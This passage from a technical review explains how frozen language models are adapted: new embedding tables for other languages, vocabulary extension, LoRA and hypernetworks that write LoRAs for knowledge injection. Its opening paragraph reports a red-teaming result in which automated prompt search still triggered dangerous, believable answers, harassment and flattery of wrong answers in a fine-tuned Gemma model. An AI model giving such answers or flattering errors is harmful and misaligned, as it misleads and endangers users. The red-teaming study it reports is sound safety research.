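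The reckless behavior remains in the fine-tuned weights, and other prompts can sometimes trigger it. An automated search found typed prompts that made 71% of Gemma's answers about sports both dangerous and believable, compared with 78% after training with the English instruction. The method also failed to contain harassment and flattery of wrong answers.

### New embeddings for a whole language

Replacing the whole vocabulary leaves the layers unchanged but means training far more vectors. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019), in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*, trained a BERT model on English, froze its layers, and learned a new embedding table for a second language from that language's Wikipedia. With 32,000 tokens and 768 numbers per token, the table holds about 25 million numbers.

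They then put the English table back and fine-tuned the layers on an English task. After that, they swapped in the second language's table and tested the model in that language. Training on the second language never updated the layers, though the English fine-tuning did.

In one test, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would give 33%, and the model averaged 67.8% over 15 languages, including English. Models trained on English and the other language together averaged 71.1%. The gap was larger when the model had to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. It scored 61.1 on word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 67.0 for joint training. Artetxe and colleagues raised the score to 66.8 by adding small trainable layers (adapters) between the frozen ones, new vectors for word positions, and some noise during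 fine-tuning. Adapters gave no overall improvement on the sentence-pair test.

They reversed the procedure to find out what had transferred, training models on other languages and then learning English embeddings for them. A model first trained on Bulgarian correctly judged whether a word had the same meaning in two English sentences 56.9% of the time, close to the 59.1% for a model trained on English. On a test of English subject–verb agreement, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 58.4%, while the English model scored 86.5%. Word meanings evidently carried over better than grammar. This makes sense if the embeddings can supply most of a word's meaning while the frozen attention layers determine how words relate to one another.

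The result shows that the layers of a model trained on one language are useful for others, but not that a new embedding table can add new concepts, since a new language mostly has new forms for familiar meanings.

Later work has used embedding-only training mainly as a first stage. Smith and colleagues added about 62,000 tokens to an 8-billion-parameter model, trained the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens of text, and then trained all the weights on another 400 billion. The table gives scores at each stage.

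| Test | Old vocabulary | New tokens, averaged subtokens | New embeddings trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| Exam in French | 56.5 | 53.1 | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Exam in Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Exam in Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |

Training the embeddings repaired most of the damage from the new vocabulary, but it left the model only slightly better at Hindi and Vietnamese than before. A lack of text probably wasn't the reason, since this stage used more text than the next one. The large gains came when the layers were trained too. Some of those gains might have come from the extra text even with the old vocabulary, but Smith and colleagues did not test this.

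*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) also starts by training the new embeddings alone, but on only about 3 billion tokens. A tenth of this text is English, which keeps the new tokens from taking too much probability from the old ones.

Other methods avoid some of the training. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (2025) trains new input embeddings to reproduce what the old ones produced inside the frozen model, and recommends matching the two about a quarter to a third of the way up the layers. This fits the evidence that models assemble words in their early layers. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) uses no gradient training. It replaces input embeddings in a frozen Gemma model with another model's, after aligning the two sets with a linear map. With a random map, the model does no better than guessing, so the frozen layers depend on how the new vectors are positioned relative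 to one another and to the original embeddings.

### Networks that write the weights

LoRA changes what a layer reads as well as what it adds. In its simplest form, it adds the product of two vectors to a weight matrix $W$. For a state $h$, the layer then computes

$$(W + v k^{\top})\,h = W h + v\,(k \cdot h).$$

The vector $k$ determines which states the layer responds to, and $v$ determines what it adds in response. For example, the matrix that kept only the first two of three numbers turned both $(2, 5, 7)$ and $(2, 5, 900)$ into $(2, 5)$. With $k = (0, 0, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the layer turns them into $(9, 5)$ and $(902, 5)$, so the third number now reaches the rest of the model.

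The same change can also store new content. If $k$ matches the model's state after "The Austral Tower opened in" and $v$ points towards "1925", the layer can supply the date even though no input embedding contains it. A new input embedding changes only $h$, and the frozen $W$ still determines how the layer maps $h$ to an output.

Fine-tuning a separate LoRA for every document is slow. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) instead trains a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network, to turn a document into a LoRA in one pass. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) trains a similar network by comparing two copies of a frozen model. One copy receives the document and a question. The other receives only the question but has the generated LoRA in its layers. Training adjusts the hypernetwork until the second copy answers like the first. The frozen model gets weights fitted to answering questions,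 whereas the vector for the Austral Tower was fitted to predicting an article.

*Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) studied how injecting knowledge with a hypernetwork improves with size. The hypernetwork received four facts from Wikidata, only one of them relevant, and produced a LoRA for a frozen Qwen2.5 model. The questions took one to four steps to answer. For example, a question might ask for the birthplace of the head of government of Marie Curie's country.

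Doubling the size of the frozen Qwen model lowered the loss by roughly 15%, while doubling the width or depth of the hypernetwork lowered it by about 6%. So even with generated weights, the loss depends a lot on the frozen model. On reworded questions from unfamiliar subjects, doubling Qwen's size lowered the loss by about 7% with the hypernetwork, 6% with ordinary LoRA and 5% with full fine-tuning.

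That last comparison is hard to interpret. Dhankhar and colleagues say that no method had access to the facts during testing, but they also describe a hypernetwork that takes the facts as input. If it did read the test facts, its advantage is unsurprising, since the fine-tuned models never saw them. The hypernetwork can also require a lot of computation. The largest had about 2.5 billion parameters, while the model it served had 1.5 billion.

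Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, reduced the compute needed by training most of the hypernetwork on small models and then moving it to DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On new documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of tokens correctly under teacher forcing with the generated LoRA, and 63.4% without it. The hypernetwork generated each LoRA in a single pass, with no training on the document, but this test measures only how well the model recites the text.

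Storing a LoRA for each document also takes space, so in *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to combine them. They found that LoRAs fine-tuned on different documents had almost nothing in common, while generated ones were much more alike. This may be because every generated LoRA contains the same general change for answering from stored information, plus a smaller part for its document, but they did not test this. If so, a developer could build the shared change into the model once and add only the content for each new document or entity, perhaps as an input vector. The soft prompts for Wikidata entities offer some support, since they helped a T5 model fine-tuned on questions much more than the frozen one.
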